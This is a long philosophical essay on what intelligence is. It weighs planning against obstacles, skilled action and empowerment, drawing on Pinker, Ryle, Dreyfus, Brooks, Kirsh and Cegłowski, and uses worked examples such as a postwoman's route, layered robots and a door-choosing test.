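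The method explains how an obstacle can lead to a new plan instead of stopping the solver. Its weakness is that the best next step sometimes makes the difference bigger. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. Halfway through the shortest solution, four people are on the far bank, and two of them have to come back. A solver that only made round trips that got more people across would be stuck there, like the bubbles under the jar. To choose a backward step, it has to search far enough ahead to find what the step makes possible.

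In the 2005 article Pinker describes desires in much the same way, as feedback mechanisms in which an agent senses the difference between its current state and a goal state and acts to reduce it. A thermostat fits this account too, but it has to act on the actual room. Newell and Simon's program tries out its actions on a description of the problem, so a bad move wastes only a little computing, whereas the same move on a real river could get a missionary killed.

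### A bridge that may be out

Suppose the postwoman's shortest route takes three steps and crosses a bridge, which is one step from the post office. On any given day there is a 0.3 probability that the river has washed the bridge out, and she can't tell until she gets there. A safe route over higher ground takes five steps and is always open.

If she makes a fixed plan to cross the bridge, she fails on 30% of days. A plan that includes turning back always gets her there. On a bad day she takes one step to the bridge, one step back and five steps along the safe route, seven in total. Her average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 steps, compared with 5 for the safe route.

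| Plan | Steps if the bridge is standing | Steps if it is out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge, whatever happens | 3 | Never arrives | None (fails on 30% of days) |
| Take the safe route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try the bridge and turn back if it is out | 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Telephone someone near the bridge first | 3 | 5 | 3.6 |

The last row shows that she would save another 0.6 of a step on average if she could find out about the bridge before leaving. A telephone call is therefore worth making if it takes her less effort than 0.6 of a step.

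She doesn't need to know the exact probability that the bridge is out. Trying the bridge beats the safe route whenever that probability is below one half, so she makes the same choice whether she estimates it at 10% or 40%.

If the bridge is out more than half the time, the postwoman does better on average by considering that possibility before she sets off. Suppose it is out on 60% of days. A postwoman who heads for the shortest route and replans only when she finds it blocked always arrives, but she takes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4 steps on average. One who considers both possibilities beforehand chooses the safe route, which takes 5 steps. Checking only whether they reached the farm would miss this difference. Romeo may have been more like the first postwoman, since James tells us only that he soon found a way round.

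The best plan also depends on the goal. If the farmer leaves after six steps, the plan with the lower average fails on 30% of days, while the safe route never fails.

### Recovering from disturbance

The oldest theories of how things cope with adversity concern disturbance, meaning anything that knocks a system off course. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff asked what it means for an animal's behaviour to be aimed at a result. He answered that a single earlier event affects both the surroundings and the animal's response, in such a way that the two would still fit together if that event had been different. When a fielder catches a ball, for example, the throw determines where the ball will land and, because he sees it, where he runs, so he would have run further left if the ball had been thrown further left.

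The philosopher Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work and identified two features of goal-directed behaviour. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. *Persistence* is the tendency to keep heading for the goal because changes in the system compensate for disturbances. Romeo shows both, since he can reach Juliet in more than one way and doesn't give up when the wall blocks him.

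A ball in a bowl does this too. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it comes back if someone pushes it up again. Nagel dealt with such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be independent, so that either could have occurred without the other. The ball fails this requirement because the push that moves it up the side also determines the force that brings it back. A heating system passes because a cold night doesn't by itself turn on the boiler. If someone disconnects the thermostat, the boiler stays off. Nagel's requirement therefore rules out the ball, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from something that plans.

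Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* counts the ball as an optimizing system, then sorts systems by how much disturbance they can withstand. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements into a much smaller set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Rolling billiard balls don't qualify, because if a player moves one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite doesn't either, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A building site with builders on it does qualify, because if someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day.

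One of Flint's examples is a short program for finding the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to bring its square closer to two. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the program works its way back down and gives the same answer. The code in the essay doesn't find the square root of two from every starting point, although Flint says the initial guess can be any number. From −1 it settles on minus the square root of two, and from 100 it overshoots by more at every step and never settles. This doesn't undermine the definition, because Flint holds that every such system has limits beyond which it stops recovering.

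Flint then imagines a ball in a valley with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball on its own stops there, but a good enough robot lifts it over. Flint calls the system with the robot more *robust* because it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and concludes that there is a continuous scale between the ball and the robot. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory could stop it working, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

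Using this scale to measure intelligence would be a mistake, and Flint doesn't propose it. A tree can lose its leaves, branches and even its whole trunk and still grow back towards full size. It can survive damage that would kill a chess grandmaster, yet it does so without comparing courses of action.

Another of Flint's measures comes closer to planning. A system is *retargetable* if a tiny change to it would make it pursue a different goal just as robustly. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill. No change that small would make a ball go there on its own, and to change the shape of a tree's leaves, someone would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once. A planner would be retargetable if it kept its goal separate from its model of the world, because it could then use the same model for another goal, as the postwoman can use the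 same map to reach a different farm. But a system can be retargetable without planning, as a thermostat is when someone turns its dial.

A thermostat has only one way to reach its goal. If someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, the thermostat keeps the boiler running until morning, while a person would get up and close the window. Pinker could say that this is why his definition mentions decisions based on rational rules as well as obstacles. The ball makes no decisions, and the thermostat has only one rule, which doesn't cover open windows. That is a fair reply, but it means that the definition excludes these systems by requiring rational choice, not by requiring resistance to obstacles.

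### Scarce knowledge, scarce time and opponents

The postwoman's main difficulty was that she didn't know the bridge was missing. The computer scientist Pei Wang gives this sort of adversity a much bigger role than Pinker gives obstacles. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited computing power, that new tasks can arrive at any time and need answers before it has considered everything, and that it can't rule out in advance what it may face.

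Under this definition, scarcity is a permanent condition that makes intelligence necessary. In chess, for example, a player who has about 30 legal moves at each turn and wants to look ten turns ahead would have to consider 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. Both players can see every piece, but neither has time to work out everything that follows from the position.

The extract in *A Cognitive Scientist's Perspective on Knowledge and Reasoning* includes an example of planning with too little knowledge. The anthropologist Louis Liebenberg describes !Xõ hunters in the Kalahari following the tracks of a wildebeest they had not seen. They could tell from trampled ground where it had slept, so they knew the tracks leading away were from that morning. Further on they found several sets of prints the same animal had made on earlier days, which meant it usually fed there. By then it was about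 midday, so they expected to find it resting in the shade nearby.

Wang's definition oddly implies that a being that knew everything and could compute anything instantly would not be intelligent, because it would have no scarcity to cope with. Some people will take this as proof that the definition is wrong. Wang's defenders can reply that such a being would have no need to think, and that we usually admire someone's intelligence because she reached a good answer without being able to check all the others. That seems right about what we admire. But if such a being has no intelligence, giving someone more knowledge or a faster brain would at some point have to make her less intelligent, and it is less clear that it ever does. A milder version of the definition avoids this problem by treating intelligence as the *capacity* to cope with scarcity, which someone can have without needing it at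 the moment.

Opponents are different again, because they respond to the plan. Suppose a rival of the postwoman takes up the planks of the bridge whenever he sees her coming. Knowing that the bridge is usually there no longer helps her. Whenever she tries it, she will need seven steps, so she should take the safe route. When an opponent can see what she is doing, she has to choose the plan that does best against his best reply, which may not be the plan with the best average result.

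Pinker thinks humans became so intelligent because they faced opponents. Following the anthropologist Irven DeVore and the psychologist John Tooby, he notes that nearly everything we eat is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way of soaking out a poison within a single lifetime, too fast for other species to evolve a response. If this is right, planning was useful because it was faster than evolution. But the argument concerns why intelligence evolved, and a trait can remain useful long after the conditions that produced it have gone. Humans also needed hands to build the traps, so the same history also fits the view that intelligence arose through handling things.

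### Habits and lookup tables

Someone can behave exactly like a planner without planning. James observed that actions which once took conscious thought, such as buttoning a coat or playing the piano, can become so automatic that people do them while thinking about something else. After twenty years on the same round, the postwoman may turn back from a missing bridge without thinking about it, even though she behaves just as she did on the day she worked out the plan.

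Those who think that intelligence involves planning can reply in two ways. One is that her habit is a record of planning she did earlier. The other is that she can still plan when the habit fails. A man whose office moved last week may drive to the old one out of habit, but he notices his mistake and works out a new route. James mentions a similar point made by the philosopher Otto Liebmann, that a man who says "twice four are two" at once becomes aware of his error, unlike a clock that runs slow. Psychologists studying jays and computer scientists studying language models often try to rule out habit by setting problems that the subject can't have encountered before.

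These replies don't answer every case. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that planning couldn't precede every intelligent act, because planning is itself an act. A system could also, in principle, store a response to every problem, including new ones.

For the bridge, such a table would need only two rows: the postwoman crosses if the bridge is standing and turns back if it isn't. Anyone who followed it would do exactly as well as the best planner. But the table grows very quickly as the world gets more complicated. If the district has 30 roads and any of them may be closed, a complete table would need a row for each of the 2³⁰ possible patterns of closures, which is over a billion rows. A planner with a map only has to remember the 30 roads and which of them are closed today.

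Ned Block described an extreme case of this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers.

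The machine could cope with any obstacle that came up within the hour. If the other person changes the subject, sets a riddle or pretends to be offended, the table already contains a reply. So if Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, intelligence can't consist in coping well with adversity, however severe or varied the adversity is.

The most common objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there were 100 sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, the table would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted this, but he was asking what we mean by "intelligent", and an imaginary case can help to answer that. If we would refuse to call the machine intelligent once we knew how it worked, then we judge intelligence by how behaviour is produced as well as by the behaviour itself.

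Legg and Hutter would still call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded widely enough, but their answer doesn't explain why it succeeds. Someone who learns that the machine looked up its reply knows why the reply was good and that the machine will have no reply in the sixty-first minute, whereas they would expect a machine that planned its reply to carry on.

The size of the table also matters in practice. Suppose a delivery robot can store only a thousand responses, but it finds a sensible route through all of the thousands of patterns of road closures its owners try. It can't be looking up every route, so it must be working out at least some of them. For any system we are likely to meet, then, coping with many unforeseen problems is good evidence of planning, though Block's machine shows that it isn't proof.

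### A mathematician at leisure

A mathematician with a pension, a warm study, no deadline and no rivals proves a theorem. She is plainly intelligent, but it is hard to say what adversity she faces.

Pinker might say that her obstacle is the difficulty of the theorem. Wang might add that she doesn't know in advance whether it is true and could never check every possible proof. She is in adverse conditions in the broad sense that her first approach will probably fail, but in that sense every problem that takes any thought involves adversity. Pinker's phrase "in the face of obstacles" would then add very little to "goals", except that the agent hasn't reached them yet.

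In a narrower sense, adverse conditions are those in which something goes wrong, such as a bridge washing away or an opponent interfering. The phrase then adds something to the definition, but the mathematician no longer meets that definition by proving her theorem.

The mathematician might still meet Pinker's definition, because he defined intelligence as an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them. She may be able to cope with all sorts of setbacks even if she faces none today. But suppose she is brilliant in her study and can't cope when anything disturbs her, like Crosby and Shevlin's Fragile Genius. Most people would call her intelligent but easily upset. If they are right, coping with disturbance is a separate, useful virtue that intelligent people may lack.

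It seems better to treat adversity in the narrower sense as evidence of intelligence rather than part of it, which is close to how James used it. A postwoman who is ready to turn back if the bridge is down is a better planner than one with a fixed plan to cross it, even on days when the bridge is standing and both cross. But an observer can see the difference only when the bridge is down. If the bridge has a 70% chance of standing on each trip, the observer has a 70% chance of seeing no difference after one trip and about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) after ten.

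This also explains why obstacles seem so important to intelligence when they only provide evidence of it. Almost everything we know about how other people choose comes from watching them when the easy option was unavailable. But this evidence can mislead. A hungry, frightened or exhausted person often plans worse than she otherwise could, so a test that adds too much hardship may measure stamina instead. A test of planning should remove some of the easy options without exhausting the person taking it.

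## Intelligence as skilled action

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains the best-known argument against putting planning first. In one of its examples, a clown trips at exactly the right moment, where all the children can see him, and doesn't hurt himself. The children applaud the fall itself, not a calculation he made before it.

Ryle argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that acting intelligently always means doing two things, considering what to do and then doing it. On this view, a chef has to recite a recipe to himself before he can cook from it. Ryle thought that a clown taking a fall does only one thing, and that the fall is intelligent because of how he does it.

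### Ryle's regress

Ryle's main argument goes like this:

1. An act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it and steered it.
2. Planning is itself an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So intelligent planning would need earlier intelligent planning, which would need still earlier planning, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of plans before acting.
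5. People do act intelligently, so the first premise is false.

The series can't begin with a stupid plan, because a stupid plan doesn't make the act that follows it clever. Ryle imagines a hero about to swim out to a drowning man. Thousands of rules could come to the hero's mind, including cooking recipes, and he shows good sense by thinking of one that matters to the rescue. If he had to plan which rule to think of, he would need another rule for that. He also has to fit a general rule to this particular emergency, which takes more than accepting the rule, since a soldier can agree with everything the strategist Clausewitz wrote and still be a poor general.

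The natural reply is that planning need not itself be planned. Newell and Simon's problem solver compares its current state with its goal without first planning how to compare them. So someone who thinks intelligence is a matter of planning can stop the regress after one step by replacing the first premise with a weaker one. On this weaker premise, outward acts are intelligent when good planning guides them, and planning is intelligent when it is good at finding courses of action that work.

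But anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Ryle's view. If planning can be intelligent because of how it is done, with no plan behind it, it is hard to see why a clown's fall can't be too. One difference is that a planner compares several courses of action, while a clown who has practised his fall for years may not. That might justify keeping the word "intelligent" mainly for planners, but doing so would need a separate argument. The regress shows only that not every intelligent act can owe its intelligence to earlier planning. Planning could still be common and important, and Ryle accepted that a chess player may need time to plan his moves.

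Ryle also pointed out that witty people can't say how they make up jokes, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. These examples are weaker evidence, because people can think without noticing it. Kirsh (1991) observes in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second without being aware of it, yet any reasonable account of what she says has to mention her ideas. Someone making up a joke may also be using ideas without being aware of it.

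Philosophers still disagree about whether a hidden process of this kind would answer Ryle. Jerry Fodor, who wanted to explain thinking as computation, admitted that he would be "in trouble" if it was a mistake to answer Ryle's questions by describing mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Tanney has argued that Fodor's replies to Ryle fail.

Ryle puts doing before planning, but he counts thinking as a kind of doing. In his view, a boy can work out a sum just as carefully in silence as aloud or on paper. His argument therefore doesn't show that intelligence requires physical action.

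### Skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made bodily skill more central. With his brother Stuart, he described how people progress from novice to expert. A learner driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice she goes by the sound of the engine, and later she can choose a plan for a tricky motorway exit. An expert approaching the same exit feels she is going too fast and eases off, without comparing options. Dreyfus called this *skilled coping*. He thought the expert had stopped using the rules rather than learned to apply them faster.

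The brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He had to add up numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master over a series of games.

This suggests that strong play doesn't always need deliberate calculation, but it was an informal test of one player. The sums occupied his conscious attention, so he may still have been comparing moves without noticing. Five seconds leaves little time to calculate, whereas players who have hours look many moves ahead. Dreyfus accepted that experts sometimes stop to deliberate, particularly in unfamiliar situations. His account fits the driver at her usual exit much better than the postwoman on the first day she finds the bridge missing.

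### Brooks's layered robots

In the early 1980s, most mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a model from the readings, made a plan and then drove their motors to carry it out. Every step had to work before the robot could do anything. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead divided the job by behaviour, into eight levels of competence that each include the ones below.

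| Level | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects |
| 1 | Wander about without hitting things |
| 2 | Head for distant places that look reachable |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes |
| 4 | Notice changes in its surroundings |
| 5 | Reason about particular objects and do tasks with them |
| 6 | Plan changes to the world and carry them out |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust its plans |

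Brooks first built a complete controller for level 0 and debugged it thoroughly, so he had a working robot from the start. He then added another layer on top for level 1, and so on, without ever altering the level 0 controller.

The bottom layer uses sonar to find nearby objects. It treats each detected point as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. A chair one metre away therefore pushes four times as hard as a similar chair two metres away. The layer adds up the pushes and, if the total is large enough, moves the robot in the resulting direction. The next layer makes the robot wander by supplying a heading, which acts as a pull in that direction. The level 2 layer looks for distant places that seem reachable and supplies a heading towards one of them.

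A higher layer overrides a lower one through the wires that connect them. It can *suppress* an input by replacing the message a lower module would have received, or *inhibit* an output by blocking the lower module's message. If the level 2 layer picks out a doorway across the room, it replaces the wandering layer's heading with the direction of the doorway. The bottom layer keeps working, so the robot still swerves if someone steps in front of it. If the level 2 layer takes too long to find a heading, the wandering layer's heading gets through, and the robot wanders instead of stopping.

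None of these three layers needs a complete picture of the room. Each module is a simple machine that monitors its input wires and sends messages, some of which get lost. The modules share no memory, and no central module directs the rest.

Brooks came to believe that the world could serve as its own model. A map of a room is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, but a robot that senses the chair when it needs to doesn't have this problem. Building and searching a model also takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. In *Intelligence without Reason*, he also argued from evolution that human intelligence had precursors, many of which other animals still have, so studying simpler abilities might help explain how thought is organised. Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing considered building a thinking robot in 1948 but rejected the idea as too slow.

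According to Jordanous (2020), Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* advocated removing explicit representations from his robots. Brooks was more cautious in his 1986 paper, where he called map making crucially important and described eight levels, three of which involve making or changing plans. People can therefore accept layered control without concluding that robots don't need planning. In 1991 he was betting that methods that worked for avoiding chairs would keep working as engineers added layers.

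Some engineers who tried the design had trouble extending it because the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks proposed that modules should communicate mainly through their effects on the world, but similar states of the world can call for different actions. For example, a robot in front of a closed door may sense much the same thing whether it has just arrived or has just come out and turned round.

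### Bodies that do some of the work

Some movement needs no controller. In the late 1980s, the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that could walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Gravity supplies the energy. One leg takes the weight while the other swings forward like a pendulum, and they swap roles when the foot lands. The length and weight of the legs set the rhythm, and a small wobble can die away over the next few steps.

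In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard use such machines to argue that a body can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. A robot with a motor at every joint needs a stream of instructions to keep its legs in step, while the passive walker gets the same result from its shape. Similarly, when a person picks up a glass, her soft fingertips mould to it, so her brain doesn't have to work out its exact shape.

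The passive walker is awkward evidence for an action-centred definition, though, because it moves gracefully and nobody thinks it is intelligent. It can't turn, choose to stop, or keep walking on a flat floor. Pfeifer and Bongard could answer that intelligence belongs to the whole system of brain, body and surroundings, and that a passive walker has only part of that system. That is reasonable, but the walker mainly lacks any way of doing something else when walking straight downhill is a mistake.

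### Where reaction gives out

Kirsh questioned Brooks's bolder claim that 97% of human activity could run without concepts, on control mechanisms we share with insects. For Kirsh, having a concept partly means recognising what several things have in common and being able to consider that something else might have it too.

He concedes a good deal to Brooks. Someone doing a jigsaw doesn't need to look ahead, because a piece that fits now never stops another piece from fitting later. If she can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap, she can try one and see where it catches.

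Pouring and stirring tea for guests may need only reaction, but the host also has to boil enough water, put out enough cups and load the tray so that it stays steady on the way to the parlour. She can't see from the kettle how many people are waiting in the next room. Kirsh thinks reaction also tends to fail when people have to predict what others will do, guard against a danger they can't yet sense, or follow a recipe. He also gives the example of rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot. Unlike placing a jigsaw piece, moving the milk to the first free space can block the only place where the pot would fit.

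Kirsh adds creative activities such as playing music, but these are less convincing because an improvising musician is a good example of Dreyfus's skilled coping.

A robot that only reacts also depends on an environment where it can make mistakes and carry on from wherever it ends up. If it has to go back, it must recognise objects that look different from behind. If its usual behaviour fails, switching to a simpler one may not help. When a radio repairman's standard fixes don't work, he has to reason about what could be causing the fault, because two radios can fail in the same way but need different repairs.

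These are examples rather than experiments. Kirsh admits that nobody can settle whether a creature has time to consult its memory before it acts unless they know how long consulting it takes. He also says the answer to the 97% question depends on how one counts abilities. Someone might spend most of her day walking, reaching and balancing, even though most of the different tasks she can do require thought. Some of this thought isn't planning. Remembering a similar case or taking advice uses concepts but doesn't require a detailed model of the world. Kirsh therefore makes a better case that people need to think than that they always need to plan.

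In *Doing without representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that robots like Brooks's had succeeded only at problems in which something in the surroundings could guide behaviour directly, as a wall does by returning a sonar echo. They thought such robots did not address problems about things that are absent or abstract.

In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin calls a thing *absent* if it sends no signal that could guide behaviour. Tomorrow's coffee, for example, is absent when someone buys the beans for it today. A thing is *abstract* if the signals it sends are too varied or noisy to use directly. The pope's belongings are abstract because his ring, robes and staff look nothing like one another, so a robot could not recognise them all as his by any single visible feature.

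Clark and Toribio's own example involves macaques. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped, so it seems they must remember what they saw. Clark and Toribio claimed only that their opponents hadn't yet provided another explanation, without claiming to have proved that none was possible.

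Facchin argues that the challenge fails because it wrongly assumes that people usually lack the information they need from their surroundings. His reply has some appeal for the coffee drinker, who might have an empty tin or a shopping list to remind her. It is harder to apply to the macaques, since a monkey sitting quietly today may look the same whether or not it groomed someone last week. Having information to hand is also different from comparing options. A shopping list can remind the coffee drinker to buy beans, but if the shop has run out, she still has to decide whether to try another shop or drink tea.

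### What later robotics kept and dropped

Robot builders kept the idea of layers but put planning at the top. By the late 1990s, many robots had a fast reactive layer, a slow planner, and a middle layer that switched behaviours on and off in sequence.

Today the planner is often a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model interprets a command, looks up relevant facts and produces a plan, which the robot's controllers carry out. In February 2025, the humanoid robot company Figure announced a similar system. Figure says a large model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while a smaller one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Brooks would recognise the fast layer that keeps running while a slower one directs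 it, but the slower layer relies on an internal description of the scene, the sort of thing he had hoped to do without.

Yuan and colleagues' list of unsolved problems gives some support to both sides of the old argument. They say robots can navigate and handle objects in real time, but often rely on rigid controllers built for particular tasks and reason poorly over many steps. This is close to Kirsh's complaint. They also say language models struggle to turn abstract instructions into particular movements, the kind of gap between plan and world that worried Brooks.

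The survey sides with Kirsh on internal models, though, arguing that language models are less reliable because they lack an explicit model of the world. It acknowledges that it contains few empirical examples, so it is better evidence of how researchers now design robots than of how well the designs work.

### Measuring the ability to act

If intelligence is the ability to act, a measure of that ability would help. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one called *empowerment*, the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensations. For example, someone who flips a light switch in a dark room can tell from the light which way she flipped it, so her action carries one bit of information to her eyes. The same action carries no information if the bulb is dead.

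In symbols, an agent's empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what it will sense, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I, is how much we learn about the result from knowing the action. "Max" means that we choose the action probabilities that make I largest.

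For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and can sense which square it is on. When nothing blocks it, its five actions lead to five different squares. If it chooses each action equally often, H(S′) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. H(S′|A) is 0 because each action determines the next square, so the agent's empowerment is 2.32 bits.

In a corner, two of the agent's moves run into walls. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) notes that researchers usually treat running into a wall as staying in the same place. The agent can therefore reach only three squares, including its own. If it still chose its five actions equally often, it would stay where it was three times out of five, and its actions would carry only 1.37 bits. Making the three results equally likely raises this to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If walls surround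 the agent completely, every action has the same result.

| Position | Different results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Boxed in | 1 | 0 bits |

More actions don't help an agent unless they have different effects. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so the agent has no empowerment. If one action starts to have a different effect, empowerment rises to 1 bit, just as if the agent had only two actions.

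Causing many changes at random also doesn't increase an agent's empowerment. If the agent were on a sheet of ice where every action sent it to one of five squares with equal probability, knowing which action it took wouldn't help us predict where it would land. H(S′) and H(S′|A) would both be 2.32 bits, so its empowerment would be 0.

Researchers can also measure empowerment over longer sequences of actions. With two turns in the open, the agent can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Looking further ahead can reveal a way out of a cramped spot. Some researchers now train programs by rewarding them for empowerment, but this doesn't always make them explore. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may stay in a fairly small area if it can switch between many states there.

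Empowerment is a good measure of what an agent *could* do, but a poor measure of intelligence. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure counts only potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, so a beginner and a grandmaster both have log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, of empowerment over the next position.

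The measure can also fail to reflect what an agent knows. Suppose a door has a four-digit lock with 10,000 possible codes. If we calculate empowerment from how the lock really works, anyone who can press four keys has 1 bit, whether or not she knows the code, because she can produce two results, an open door or a closed one.

### The bulldozer

Intelligence is more than the power to change things. A bulldozer with a jammed throttle can flatten a house without any understanding of houses. It has more of this power than a watchmaker, but it is not more intelligent.

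Empowerment deals with part of this problem, because a bulldozer that can only go straight ahead has one possible result and so no empowerment. But once someone frees the controls, the range of possible results is the same whether the operator is an expert or pulls levers at random.

The best answer for people who hold an action-centred view is that they meant skilled control rather than force. Ryle provides a useful account of such control. A good clock keeps time and a well-trained circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent, because meeting a standard isn't enough. An intelligent performer applies the standard herself. She is ready to notice and correct her mistakes, repeat what worked and learn from other people's example. An expert bulldozer driver who feels the blade catch on a pipe lifts it before the pipe bursts. A more powerful engine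 would let her move more earth, but it wouldn't make her better at detecting buried pipes.

This is a good answer to the bulldozer example, but it brings the action-centred view much closer to the view that intelligence is planning towards goals. Skilled control already involves a goal, because mistakes are mistakes only by some standard of success. The action-centred view still differs in requiring the control to be physical, but the bulldozer example doesn't justify that requirement. Neither does Ryle, who thought people could show the same care in working out a sum.

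Brooks's appeal to evolution would support the causal claim that intelligence arises through action, if human thought did develop out of the control of moving bodies. But it wouldn't follow that every intelligent act is physical. An air traffic controller who never touches a plane, for example, can be as intelligent as the pilots she directs.

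## Telling good choices from ample means

An expert bulldozer driver makes better choices than a novice, but a novice with a bigger machine may move more earth in a day. The amount moved depends on the driver's judgement and knowledge of the ground, but also on fuel and the size of the machine, so someone who sees only the two heaps can't tell which driver is more intelligent.

### Eight doors

Suppose food lies behind one of eight doors, each equally likely, and a clue on the wall shows which one. One agent, the reasoner, can read the clue. The other, the guesser, can't, so it chooses at random. Each agent gets one turn, and we can give each any of four bodies.

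The first body can open any one door. With it, the reasoner always finds the food and the guesser finds it one time in eight. The second body also opens one door, but it can reach only doors 1 and 2. The reasoner finds the food whenever it is behind one of those, which is a quarter of the time, and the guesser still finds it one time in eight. The third body opens any four doors at once, so the reasoner always finds the food and the guesser finds it half the time. The fourth has no outputs, so neither agent ever finds the food.

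| Body | Reasoner | Guesser | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens any one door | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Reaches only doors 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 bit |
| Opens any four doors at once | 1 | 1/2 | 6.13 bits |
| No outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A guesser that can open four doors therefore does twice as well as a reasoner that can reach only two. Repeating the test doesn't help, because repetition evens out luck and the guesser's advantage comes from its body. Over 100 trials the guesser would get about 50 meals and the reasoner about 25, so an observer who judged by meals would become more confident of the wrong answer.

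The last column gives each body's empowerment, assuming that the agent can see which doors are open. The first body can produce eight different results, and log₂ 8 is 3 bits. There are 70 ways to choose four doors out of eight, and log₂ 70 is 6.13 bits. These figures are the same for both agents, so empowerment can be used to rank the bodies but not to tell which agent chooses better.

To rank the minds, we have to compare the two agents within a single row, where they have the same body. The reasoner does better in every row where the body can open a door. But the gap is 7/8 in the first row, 1/8 in the second and 1/2 in the third, so the comparison shows which agent chooses better but gives no stable measure of how much better. A body that opened all eight doors would produce a tie, just as a body with no outputs does. Both ties result from the test rather than from equal ability, since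 one agent can still read the clue and the other can't.

We can't give a crow a dolphin's body, so with real animals we may need another method. One is to divide each agent's result by the best result its body allows. The reasoner that can reach two doors gets 1/4 out of a possible 1/4, or 100%, while the guesser that opens four gets 1/2 out of a possible 1, or 50%. This ranks them correctly despite their different bodies. The score is undefined for an agent without outputs, because it would be 0 divided by 0. We also need to know the best possible result, which is easy to work out for eight doors but very hard for a crow in a wood.

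### Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a real-life example of the reasoner with a weak body in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could predict the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but if it didn't want to go in, he couldn't make it, however much he had studied cats.

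Cegłowski was arguing against people who fear that a machine far more intelligent than us would take over the world. He expected some of them to call the example unfair because Hawking was disabled, and replied that such a machine would also start out without a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. The reply is fair, but it also exposes a gap in the example, because Hawking could talk to people too and could have asked someone to pick up the cat.

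Cegłowski's next example is Einstein, who could pick up the cat himself. If the cat resisted, Einstein would have to use force, and the cat might well win. Cegłowski says using force has nothing to do with intelligence, which goes a little too far. Someone who stands the carrier on end and lowers the cat in backwards will probably do better than an equally strong person who pushes it in head first, though even a good method can fail if the cat uses its claws.

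In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks tried to kill large numbers of emus to help farmers, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed. Cegłowski jokes that the emus had adopted guerrilla tactics, and it is a joke because nobody seriously thinks they were more intelligent than the army.

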